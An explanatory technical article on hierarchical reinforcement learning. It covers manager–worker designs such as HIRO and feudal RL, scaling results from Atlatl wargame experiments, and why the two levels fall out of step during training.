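# Why hierarchical reinforcement learning struggles to coordinate a manager with its workers as environments grow

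## What are the manager and the worker in hierarchical reinforcement learning?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act on more than one time scale. One part of the program, the manager, picks an intermediate target and keeps it for a while. Another part, the worker, takes the individual steps toward that target. Researchers have pursued the idea since at least the early 1990s, largely because long tasks are hard to learn one step at a time and many of them seem to break up into shorter ones. They usually test it in mazes and on simulated robots. Hierarchical agents have succeeded on some tasks where ordinary agents made almost no progress, but on others they have done worse as the environment grew, even though the design is meant for large environments.

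### Learning with a single level

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$, a description of the environment such as the positions of all the pieces on a board, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $R_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions.

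What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with the later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a quicker route scores higher because a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps but 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

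A value function estimates the return in advance. $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps to its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, corrects its estimate after each step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[R_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the next state. Each correction therefore passes information about a distant reward back by only one step, which is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task.

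Agents often store past experience as tuples $(s_t, a_t, R_t, s_{t+1})$ in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it, so each tuple can be used many times. Murphy adds that random sampling keeps the learner from training on long runs of neighbouring, nearly identical steps. Because the stored tuples come from older versions of the policy, the algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from behaviour other than its own current behaviour, as Q-learning can. For a flat agent, which has a single level that chooses every action, old tuples also stay accurate as long as the environment's rules don't change. In a board game, for example, a move changes the board in the same way whether a novice policy or a trained one chose it.

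### Splitting the agent in two

In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a clean modern version of the split, an agent named HIRO, which they tested on a simulated four-legged robot. Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state and issues a new subgoal $g_t$. In HIRO, the subgoal is a desired change of state, such as how far and in which direction the body should move and how the limbs should be positioned. Only the worker acts on the environment, choosing a primitive action at each step based on the state and the current subgoal, $(s_t, g_t)$.

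The worker's reward is intrinsic, which means that the agent generates it internally. In HIRO it is the distance by which the worker misses its target, with a minus sign:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose for simplicity that the state is a position on a plane. The robot is at (2, 3) and the subgoal is (4, 0), so the target is (6, 3). If the robot moves to (3, 3), it is 3 units from the target and the worker's reward is −3. A fixed rule then changes the subgoal to (3, 0), which keeps the target at (6, 3). The reward formula doesn't include the task, so a worker can score well by quickly reaching a target that doesn't help complete it.

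The manager learns from the environment's rewards. Its learning algorithm treats the whole stretch of $c$ steps as if it were a single step and stores

$$\left(s_t,\; g_t,\; \textstyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1} R_{t+k},\; s_{t+c}\right).$$

This tuple has the same form as the flat agent's, with the subgoal in place of the action, so any standard off-policy algorithm can use it. But where the robot ends up after $c$ steps depends on how the worker pursued the subgoal, and the worker is still learning. The same subgoal can therefore produce a different result later in training, which is one form of non-stationarity.

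In a task of 1,000 steps with $c = 10$, a flat agent makes 1,000 decisions and the manager makes 100. The worker still chooses all 1,000 actions, with a separate target for each stretch of ten. Suppose the only reward comes at the last step and $\gamma = 0.99$. At the first step, the flat agent gives that reward a weight of $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. A standard algorithm that learns from the manager's tuples discounts once per decision, so the manager's weight is $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37. One-step corrections also have to carry the reward back over only 99 links, compared with 999 for the flat agent. However, the manager can't react between decisions, so if an order turns out badly after two steps, it stays in place for another eight.

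### Options and semi-Markov decisions

Much of the theory uses options, which are more general than subgoals with a fixed time limit. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by the set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, would reach for the knob and turn it, and would stop once the door was open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, and HIRO's subgoals can be treated as options that can start anywhere and stop after $c$ steps. An agent that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, which differs from a Markov decision process in that a decision may last any number of steps. If it lasts $k$ steps, the value of what follows is discounted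 by $\gamma^k$. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, so the usual guarantees that learning will converge still apply. These guarantees don't cover a worker in training, because its policy is still changing.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

The term "manager" is older than the options framework. In their 1993 paper *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton modeled their hierarchy on a feudal estate, where each manager has absolute power over the level below it and answers to the level above. They set two rules for this hierarchy.

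Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its worker for reaching the subgoal it set, whether or not that helps the manager achieve its own goal. A worker that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happened to achieve what the manager wanted. This is meant to help the lower levels become competent early, since they can learn from bad subgoals as well as good ones, even if the agent has never completed the task.

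Information hiding limits what each level can observe. A manager sees the environment only in as much detail as its own choices require. It sees whether its worker carried out an order and what penalties the worker incurred, but not how the worker did it. The worker does not see the order its manager was given. Each level therefore has far fewer states to learn about. HIRO still rewards the worker only for carrying out its manager's orders, but it largely drops information hiding, since both of its levels observe the full state.

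Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze with a barrier and a goal in an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter again until they reached single squares, which gave an 8×8 maze four levels. Each region had its own manager. Managers at the middle levels could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region of the same size, or a search for the goal inside the current region. The top level could only order a search, and the bottom level could only move. A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had followed its order, because the results of doing something else wouldn't show how good the order was.

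On a maze of 32×32 squares, the feudal agent was at first slower than standard one-step Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong region. After a while it learned to reach the goal much faster than the standard agent did. The paper attributes this advantage to exploration, since once a high level had settled on some part of the maze, it could send the agent straight there. The experimenters then moved the goal, with much the same result. The feudal agent was slow to stop searching in the old place, but it explored efficiently from then on because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze.

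Dayan and Hinton also tested mazes of other sizes, and the results suggested that the feudal agent overtook the flat one after fewer rounds of learning as the task became more complex. This is the benefit hierarchy is meant to provide, but the result needs some caution because the paper gives no numbers for it and Dayan and Hinton say they made little effort to tune the learning parameters. The division into quarters also suited the maze because each region covered a contiguous patch of squares, and they expected poor performance without that.

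The trained agent also had flaws. At one square near the barrier, it preferred to go north when south was better, because of where the region boundaries fell. Each worker had to learn to satisfy every order its manager might give, including orders that no good plan would contain. The authors were more concerned that the task stops being Markov at the upper levels, because what happens next depends on details that a coarse view leaves out. They thought this could make a problem impossible to solve.

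### What the split is supposed to gain

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), groups the main benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning under exploration, credit assignment and transfer.

Exploration is the easiest of these to quantify. An agent that has learned nothing moves more or less at random, and random steps mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each step along a line goes forward or backward, someone who takes 1,000 unit steps typically ends up about 32 steps from the start (the square root of 1,000). If each toss decides the direction for ten steps, the typical distance is 100. A manager that picks subgoals at random makes the agent move in these longer runs, provided that the worker can reach the subgoals, which it often cannot do early in training.

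Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a later reward. Sutton and colleagues show how options can speed this up in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each room has two options, one leading to each exit. They computed values by repeated sweeps over the grid, starting from a goal in one of the hallways. Correct values spread one cell per sweep with ordinary actions but one room per sweep with the hallway options, so two sweeps were enough to give every state an accurate value. These options were supplied in advance with exact models of where they led, and an agent that must first learn its options has more to do.

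The feudal agent showed transfer, or reuse, when its goal moved. A worker that can reach any nearby spot on request stays useful when the task changes, and only the manager has to learn again. For a single task, Klissarov and colleagues point out that finding a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem with a flat agent. The extra effort is worthwhile mainly when the agent can use the same skills many times or gets them from existing data.

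Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate how much each of these contributes in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, and found the contributions very unequal. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get around a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. Hierarchical agents with $c = 10$ did well, while flat agents made hardly any progress. They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. If hierarchy made the learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind the hierarchical one. It was competitive on every task except the corridor, once its updates summed the rewards over a few steps at a time. They also varied the manager's interval for training separately from its interval for exploring, and found that the training interval made little difference as long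 as it was more than one step.

Most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration, and flat agents with exploration methods borrowed from hierarchy performed about as well as the hierarchical ones. The paper acknowledges that it tested only four tasks with one kind of robot. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that a manager has an easier problem to learn because it makes a tenth of the decisions.

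### What a fixed set of subgoals can rule out

In a Markov decision process that the agent fully observes, some flat policy is always optimal, so a hierarchy cannot improve on the best possible performance. It can make that performance unreachable, though, because a fixed set of subgoals may exclude the best policy.

In the four-rooms grid, Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room. The hallway options lead only to hallways, so no sequence of them ends at the goal. An agent limited to these options could reach it only by chance. A third of moves in this grid go astray, and the agent sometimes landed on the goal while travelling between hallways. It still found the goal sooner than a flat agent in the first episodes, but it did worse in the long run. Letting the agent use ordinary actions as well removed this limit but also reduced its advantage over a flat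 agent.

Feudal designs are more prone to this problem than options are, because each level pursues a local target and the worker is only told which states to reach. Murphy gives the example of driving in a circle, a skill that no target state can describe.

Coordination between a manager and its workers is hardest when several of these problems occur together. What the manager learns about its orders can become outdated as the worker carrying them out changes. Their rewards can conflict, since the worker is rewarded for following orders and the manager for results. A coarse view of the environment reduces the manager's work but can hide details it needs to choose the right order. All of these problems can occur in a small maze, but a larger environment adds more states to visit, more places to send a worker, and usually a longer wait before any reward.

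## How much harder does learning become on a larger board?

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have studied this question in Atlatl, a turn-based wargame simulator. Christian Darken, a computer scientist at the school, wrote it for experiments with learning agents. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes Atlatl's combat model as deterministic and deliberately simple. The same attack in the same position always does the same damage.

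Two sides, blue and red, play on a board of hexagons. They alternate phases, and in each phase one side gives each of its units one action. *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) describes an early version of the game with boards of any size, five kinds of terrain and four kinds of unit, from infantry to artillery. The experiment on board size in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) uses a simpler version in which every unit is infantry, which moves one hexagon at a time and can attack only a neighbouring hexagon.

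Each unit starts with 100 points of strength. Blue's score rises by one point for each point of strength red loses and falls by one for each point blue loses. A unit whose strength drops below 50 leaves the board, and its remaining strength counts as lost, so destroying a unit is worth 100 points in total. Urban hexagons represent cities. If there is only one, the side that last entered it earns 24 points per phase, even after its unit has moved on. Cannon and Goericke's version counted blue's losses double, so scores from different Atlatl studies aren't always on the same scale.

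The opponent in Black's experiment is Pass-Agg, a scripted agent, which follows hand-written rules and doesn't learn. Pass-Agg compares the total strength of the two sides and takes the offensive if its own side is at least as strong. A unit with enemies next to it attacks one of them at random. Any other unit moves to a neighbouring hexagon or stays where it is. On the offensive, it picks the hexagon with the smallest combined distance to the nearest enemy and the nearest city. On the defensive, it picks the hexagon closest to a city.

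Black can also choose how often starting positions recur. With repeated starts, the simulator generates a few positions, say five, and cycles through them. With fresh starts, it generates a new position for every game, so an agent can't rely on memorised openings. According to Black, earlier agents that observed the whole Atlatl board did well on boards up to about 5×5 with five or fewer repeated starts, but usually did poorly on larger boards or with more starts unless their designers added substantial extra techniques.

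### Counting the positions

Doubling the side of a board quadruples the number of cells. A single piece then has four times as many places to be, 400 on a 20×20 board against 100 on a 10×10 board. (Researchers have tested hierarchical agents on boards of both sizes.) With nine identical units and no more than one to a cell, the numbers of possible arrangements are

$$\binom{100}{9} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{12} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{400}{9} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{17}.$$

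The count rises by a factor of about 350,000. Most of this increase comes from each of the nine units having four times as many cells to stand on, which alone multiplies the count by $4^9$, or 262,144.

The number of possible positions grows polynomially with the board's width and exponentially with the number of units, so the common description of it as exponential growth is only partly right. If the number of units stays at $k$, the count grows roughly as $n^{2k}$, where $n$ is the board's width. Each new unit with its own strength multiplies the count by roughly the number of free cells. Larger wargames usually have more units as well as more room. With ten units per player on the 10×10 board and twenty per player on the 20×20 board, the count goes from about $10^{26}$ to about $3 \times 10^{66}$, even before including the units' strengths, the owner of the city and the current phase.

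Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, report that one Atlatl scenario with two units a side has just over 13,000 states, and another, "city-inf-5", has about a billion. The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which isn't practical with a billion states. Anderson and colleagues still trained a policy for the larger scenario in about 500,000 games, or about 20 minutes at their rate of 2.5 milliseconds per game. Those games covered only a very small fraction of the states.

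They could do this because they trained the policy against 16 scripted opponents and guaranteed its results only against those 16. A different opponent might steer the game into states that never came up in training. When they trained the policy for red without those opponents, it did worse against some of them than its own value estimates predicted. How much an agent has to learn therefore depends on which states come up in play, and most of a billion states may never come up.

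### Does training time grow exponentially?

Black and Darken (2024) state in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* that the training time needed to reach a given performance often grows exponentially with complexity. Their board-size experiment doesn't measure this growth, because it gives every agent the same amount of training and compares the scores.

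Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the computation needed for learning grows with board size in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. Each time the side grew by one, the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold, and the computation needed to do any better than random play rose fourfold.

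This growth is strictly exponential, and a factor of seven per step comes to about 118,000 from 3×3 to 9×9. The number of possible positions grew far faster. Each Hex cell is empty or holds either player's token, so there are at most $3^9$ arrangements (about 20,000) on the smallest board and $3^{81}$ (about $4 \times 10^{38}$) on the largest. This upper limit rose by a factor of about $10^{34}$, while the training required rose by a factor of about $10^5$. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card.

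Jones also found that using ten times as much computation produced about the same gain in playing strength on every board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates this result and cites similar growth with computation in Connect Four and Pentago. In these games, a larger board delays progress but doesn't increase the multiple of computation needed for each further gain. The factor of seven may not hold in Atlatl, where Black's agents don't search ahead and a side has several units to move.

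The amount of training needed can grow much more slowly when there is only one thing to move. *A Mobile Agent-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework for Energy-Balanced Data Collection* (2026) describes a hierarchical agent that controls a single mobile device that travels among wireless sensors, collecting their data and recharging them. When the grid grew from 7×7 to 20×20, the agent's table of Q-values grew about eightfold, in exact proportion to the number of cells, but the number of training episodes before learning settled rose only from 23 to 60.

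Results got worse on larger grids. With 1,000 sensors, the average time before the first sensor ran out of energy fell from 230.9 seconds on a 7×7 grid to 115.3 seconds on a 10×10 grid, because one device takes longer to get back to each cell when there are more cells. A lower score on a larger board can mean the task is harder, even if the agent has learned it well.

### Flat agents on boards from 3×3 to 12×12

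Black trained flat agents on ten sizes of square board, from 3×3 to 12×12, using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. The agent plays blue and handles one unit at a time. It chooses among seven actions, one for each neighbouring hexagon and one for doing nothing. Every board has one city and no other special terrain. On a board of side $n$, each side has between $n/2$ and $n$ units and the game lasts $4n$ phases. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, then played 100,000 evaluation games against Pass-Agg. Both training and evaluation used fresh starts.

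Each board size had two agents, which differed in what they observed. The global-view agent received 18 grids, each as large as the board. One grid marked the unit about to move, another gave the strength of each red unit, and others covered features such as terrain and city ownership. Together, the grids contained 450 numbers on a 5×5 board and 2,592 on a 12×12 board.

The local-view agent received 18 grids of 7×7 on every board, or 882 numbers. To make each grid, the program first shifts the board so that the unit about to move is at the centre, and copies the 5×5 block around that unit without any change. This leaves the 24 cells around the edge of the 7×7 grid. Each of them stands for a direction, a sector 15 degrees wide, and summarises everything in that sector beyond the central block. The program multiplies each distant value by a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the unit:

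$$w(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le 3 \\ 1 - 0.9\,\dfrac{d-3}{4} & 3 < d < 7 \end{cases}$$

The weight is 0.1 at seven hexagons and falls slowly beyond that, to about 0.07 at ten. Finally, the program adds up the weighted values in each sector, caps the total at 1 and writes it into the edge cell.

The agent can therefore tell only roughly what lies in each direction. An enemy at half strength four hexagons away produces almost the same number as one at full strength between five and six hexagons away. Several weak units in one sector can look like a single strong one.

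The table gives average scores for both kinds of agent, for Pass-Agg playing blue against itself, and for a random agent. The last column rescales the local-view scores so that random play is 0% and Pass-Agg is 100%.

| Side of board | Local view | Global view | Pass-Agg | Random | Local view, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 181.4 | 31.5 | 50.0 | −339.5 | 134% |
| 4 | 227.7 | −203.9 | 97.4 | −465.7 | 123% |
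| 5 | 225.3 | −488.6 | 124.3 | −628.8 | 113% |
| 6 | 88.4 | −653.8 | 124.5 | −724.2 | 96% |
| 7 | −154.0 | −808.8 | 133.2 | −865.4 | 71% |
| 8 | −394.6 | −885.5 | 130.6 | −948.0 | 51% |
| 10 | −620.2 | −1116.0 | 134.9 | −1158.4 | 42% |
| 12 | −908.6 | −1307.1 | 128.7 | −1364.6 | 31% |

The local-view agent beat Pass-Agg's score on the three smallest boards, fell behind it at size 6 and was losing heavily by size 12. The global-view agent never matched Pass-Agg's score and was close to random play from size 6 on. Pass-Agg's score stayed near 130 from size 5 upward. Since Pass-Agg was playing against a copy of itself, its positive score must come from an advantage of the blue side, perhaps moving first.

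### Why a fixed-size input was not enough

At size 7, both agents received 882 numbers, but the local-view agent scored −154.0 and the global-view agent −808.8. On the 3×3 board, the local-view agent still did better, even though it received 882 numbers and the global-view agent received 162. Its advantage must therefore come from how the local view arranges the information.

Black and Darken had expected the global view to do at least as well on the smallest boards. They suggest that keeping the unit at the centre helps the agent generalise. An enemy immediately to the unit's left always appears in the same input cell, wherever the two are on the board. In the global view, the enemy's cell changes with their position, so the agent has to learn that these are all the same situation.

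Performance collapsed as the board grew even though the local view stayed the same size, so input size can't be the whole difficulty. One likely reason is that a larger board puts more units around the agent, in more combinations of direction and distance, so the 882 inputs take on values they never had on a small board.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives an example where the number of situations stays fixed, a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent never observes its position, only whether each move took it closer to the goal or farther away. To act almost optimally, it only has to reduce its history of moves and feedback to one of eight directions of movement. An agent that learned to do this from starts within three steps of the goal could also find a goal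 hundreds of steps away.

Researchers have proved a limit on how much performance an agent can lose when it moves to new starting positions. Their analysis suggests that coping with larger tasks requires a small, finite set of abstract states, which are groups of situations that the agent treats as the same. It doesn't explain how an agent should discover such a set, and a wargame may not have one as small as eight states.

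*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three methods on gridworlds from 6×6 to 10×10. All three did worse as the world grew, but the performance of a planning agent with a bottleneck, which limits how many objects it considers at once, declined more slowly than that of one without.

Similarly, Pass-Agg's rules refer only to total strengths and distances, so they work unchanged on any board. At size 12 it played far better than either learning agent, which shows that a short list of rules is enough to play at that level. The learning agents didn't find a policy that good in the training they had.

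### How far the scores can be compared

The possible range of scores grows with the board. A side can earn at most $96n$ points from the city ($24$ points for each of $4n$ phases) and up to $100n$ from destroying the other side's units. The worst possible score is therefore about −980 at size 5 and −2,352 at size 12. A score of −908.6 is near-total defeat on the smaller board but less than half of the worst case on the larger one. The rescaled scores avoid much of this problem, and they still fall from 113% to 31% between the same two sizes, so performance does decline.

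Chance in the evaluation games can't explain it either, since the standard errors are all below four points. But these errors don't cover differences between training runs, and a second agent trained the same way might have scored differently.

The fixed training budget is a more serious limitation. A training step is one action by one unit. At size 5, blue has about four units and ten phases, so a game lasts up to 40 steps and the budget covers about 250,000 full games. At size 12, with about nine units and 24 phases, a game lasts up to 216 steps and the budget covers about 46,000. The agents on large boards therefore had fewer games to learn a harder task. Black and Darken expect that with more training the local-view agent would stay ahead of Pass-Agg on larger boards, but this experiment doesn't test that.

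The learning settings didn't change with the board either. Black used a discount factor of 0.93 per decision throughout. On the 5×5 board, a unit needs four moves to cross. With four units to move, that takes about 16 decisions, and a reward on arrival has a weight of 0.31. On the 12×12 board, crossing takes about 99 decisions and the weight is 0.0008. A distant city there would hardly affect the agent's choices, even if the agent knew exactly where it was. A manager is supposed to shorten this kind of delay. Black didn't try other discount factors in this experiment, so it is unknown how much the delay contributed to the collapse.

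The training reward also differed from the score in the table. At each step, agents received any increase in the score, multiplied by the fraction of blue's original strength that remained, and they received a 25-point bonus at the end of the game. A fall in the score counted as zero, so an agent in a losing position received the same immediate reward for a small loss as for a large one. Losing positions were common on the large boards.

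The number of units and the length of the game grew with the board, so the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of more space. Separating them would require tests on larger boards with the same number of units and phases.

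## Why do the manager and its workers fall out of step?

A manager makes fewer decisions than the flat agents in Atlatl did, but it relies on workers to carry them out, and the two levels can fall out of step. During training, each level keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. During play, even after the agent has finished learning, the manager may replace an order before its workers have finished it, or leave it in place long after most of them have.

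### How each level changes the other's problem

As the worker learns, the same subgoal $g$ can come to lead to a different result $c$ steps later. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, give the probability of each result, which in slightly different notation is

$$P(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g;\, \pi_w) = \sum \prod_{k=0}^{c-1} \pi_w(a_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k}, g)\, P(s_{t+k+1} \mid s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the worker's policy, and the sum covers every sequence of actions and intermediate states that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+c}$. The product includes the worker's policy once for each of the $c$ steps, so small changes in it can add up over an order.

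Suppose a manager sends its worker to a spot ten squares down a corridor and allows ten steps. At each step, the worker moves forward with probability 0.90 and otherwise stays put, so it arrives on time with probability $0.90^{10}$, or 0.35. If training raises the chance of a forward move by 5 percentage points, to 0.95, the chance that the manager's order succeeds rises by 25 points, to 0.60.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define non-stationarity as the size of this change from one training update to the next:

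$$d = \max_{s,\,g}\; D_{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid s, g;\, \pi_w^{\text{new}}),\; P(\cdot \mid s, g;\, \pi_w^{\text{old}})\big)$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions give to any one event. It is 0.25 for the order in the corridor.

Kreidieh and colleagues also derive an upper limit on $d$ from how much the worker's policy changes in one update. Their limit is very loose. In the corridor it comes to about $10^{25}$, although a total variation distance can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a tighter one:

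$$d \le \sqrt{c\,\varepsilon / 2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the worker's new and old policies in any state. In the corridor, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.017 and the limit is 0.29, not far above the true value. The limit rises with the square root of $c$, so an equally large update to the worker can disturb the manager more if the manager decides less often.

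The manager's reward can also change, even if the worker always reaches its subgoal. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two worker policies that reach the same place but collect total rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. A manager that learned the subgoal's value from the first policy would badly underrate it under the second.

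The manager's learning affects the worker as well. A worker learns to do well on average over the orders it receives:

$$J_w = \sum_g P(g;\, \pi_m)\, J_w(g)$$

$J_w(g)$ is the worker's expected intrinsic return when its order is $g$, and $P(g;\, \pi_m)$ is the share of orders for $g$ under the manager's policy $\pi_m$. These shares shift as the manager learns. When Black trained Managers for Atlatl, each chose among nine orders, at first entirely at random and later at random only 5% of the time. With those settings, every order starts with an 11% share, and an order that the manager no longer favours falls to about 0.6%. A worker learning at the same time would get a twentieth of its earlier practice at that order. (Black's workers followed scripts at that stage, so this didn't happen to them.)

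The manager affects only which tasks the worker practises, so the worker's records of what its actions did stay accurate, as a flat agent's do. But the worker changes the results of the manager's decisions, so the manager's records go out of date.

### Learning alongside other learners

The same difficulty arises when several separate agents learn in one environment. If two robots are learning to carry a table together, the result of one robot's step depends on what the other has learned so far. Kreidieh and colleagues explicitly compare this multi-agent setting to a hierarchy. With several agents, a full description of one agent's decision problem has to include the policies of all the others. Likewise, in a hierarchy, the manager's problem includes the worker's policy, and vice versa.

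They also compare subgoals to messages between agents. A message is of little use until the receiver has learned how to respond to it, and early in training a worker can't reach any subgoal reliably. If a subgoal brings little reward, the manager can't tell from the reward alone whether the subgoal was bad or the worker unskilled. A subgoal that earns a reward of 10 when it succeeds, but succeeds only 20% of the time, averages 2, the same as one that always succeeds and earns 2. The worker might need more practice in the first case, and the manager might need to choose a different subgoal in the second. The manager's stored experience includes the state the worker reached, which would help distinguish the two cases, but a standard value estimate reduces both to the same average.

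The comparison with separate agents is imperfect because such agents may have conflicting interests and may not know each other's policies. A manager and its worker are parts of one program, so a designer can give either one access to the other's policy or learning signal.

A hierarchy built from options has even more parts that can change. Klissarov and colleagues point out that such an agent may have to learn each option's policy and reward, where the option can start and when it should stop, as well as a manager's policy for choosing among options. These parts are usually defined in terms of each other, so learning one changes the learning problem for the rest. Flat agents have a mild form of this problem. In actor-critic methods, for example, one part of the agent learns to act while another learns to evaluate those actions. But Klissarov and colleagues consider it a fundamental challenge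 for hierarchies because so many parts change, and they think it is poorly understood in both theory and experiments. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) similarly says that changes in the worker often destabilise joint training.

A changing worker doesn't always make the manager's problem unlearnable, however. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns both levels at once, and proves that it succeeds if the worker's dynamics meet two conditions. The experience it needs then grows polynomially with the parameters of the problem. For tasks with a distant goal and sparse rewards, the paper proves a smaller upper bound on this experience than the one for the corresponding flat algorithm, although comparing upper bounds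 doesn't settle which algorithm would learn faster in practice.

The levels can also be mismatched when neither is still changing. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) considers robots whose upper level plans a series of target images and whose lower level moves the robot toward them. Even if designers train each level well on a fixed set of data, the upper level may plan steps that suit the task but are beyond the lower level's ability. The lower level may also be poorly prepared for the targets that the upper level tends to choose. Holding one level fixed therefore lets the other train without having to adjust to its changes, but the two levels still need to suit each other.

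### How a manager can give up on a good subgoal

Changes in the worker do the most harm when the manager reacts by avoiding the subgoals that the worker most needs to practise. Suppose a manager can choose between subgoal A, which is difficult and worth 10, and subgoal B, which is easy and worth 4. A failed attempt earns nothing.

| Subgoal | Reward | Early success rate | Early average | Later success rate | Later average |
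|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| B | 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 90% | 3.6 |

Early in training, the manager is right to prefer B. Once the worker has improved, A is worth more than twice as much. Suppose the manager's replay buffer holds 900 early attempts at A, and its estimate is the average over all the attempts in the buffer. After $n$ new attempts at the higher success rate, A looks better than B when

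$$\frac{900 \times 2 + 8n}{900 + n} > 3.6$$

This requires $n > 327.3$, so the manager needs about 328 new attempts before it changes its mind.

Those attempts will come slowly because the manager prefers B. If it chooses among nine orders and picks at random 5% of the time, it orders A about once in every 180 decisions. Collecting 328 attempts takes about 59,000 decisions. An agent that makes 100 manager decisions per episode would need around 590 episodes, earning less than it could in each one.

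The buffer causes only part of this delay. A manager without one, which moves its estimate 1% of the way toward each new result, would need about 31 attempts on average. Those attempts would still take about 5,600 decisions because the manager rarely chooses A. Deleting old experience would help the estimate adapt faster but also discard data that is still useful, and it is hard to know when an old attempt has become misleading.

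This example assumes that the worker gets better at A without being ordered there. That could happen if A lies further along the same corridor as B, so practice at B also helps with A. But if A requires a separate skill, the worker may stay at 20% there. The manager's estimate of 2 is then correct, and preferring B is the best choice with the current worker. Methods such as HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) rewrite outdated orders in the manager's records, but that alone doesn't make the manager order A more often.

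Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured a closely related effect in how an agent learns an option's initiation set, the states from which it may start the option. The usual method trains a classifier on past attempts, labeling states from successful attempts as good places to start and states from failed attempts as bad ones. Failures from early in training stay in the data after the worker has improved. Once the classifier excludes a state, the agent also stops starting the option there, so the worker gets little practice from that state.

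The experimenters tested this in a small grid of four rooms and on the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The options had fixed targets, such as the centre of a room or a key. In each episode, the experimenters placed the agent in a range of starting states, recorded whether the classifier would allow the option, then ran it either way and checked whether it succeeded. The agent could learn from a run only if the classifier had allowed it, so the experimenters could check excluded states without giving the worker extra practice.

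The standard classifier became less accurate over time. The worker improved, but the set of states in which the agent would use it stayed small. Two new methods, which tracked the worker's current chance of success, were more accurate and produced workers that succeeded from more states. Bagaria and colleagues measured the number of states from which the worker succeeded separately because accuracy alone can be misleading. A classifier that rejects every state is perfectly accurate if the worker never improves, but the option is useless. A manager has much the same problem if it correctly estimates a low value for A and so never lets the worker practise it.

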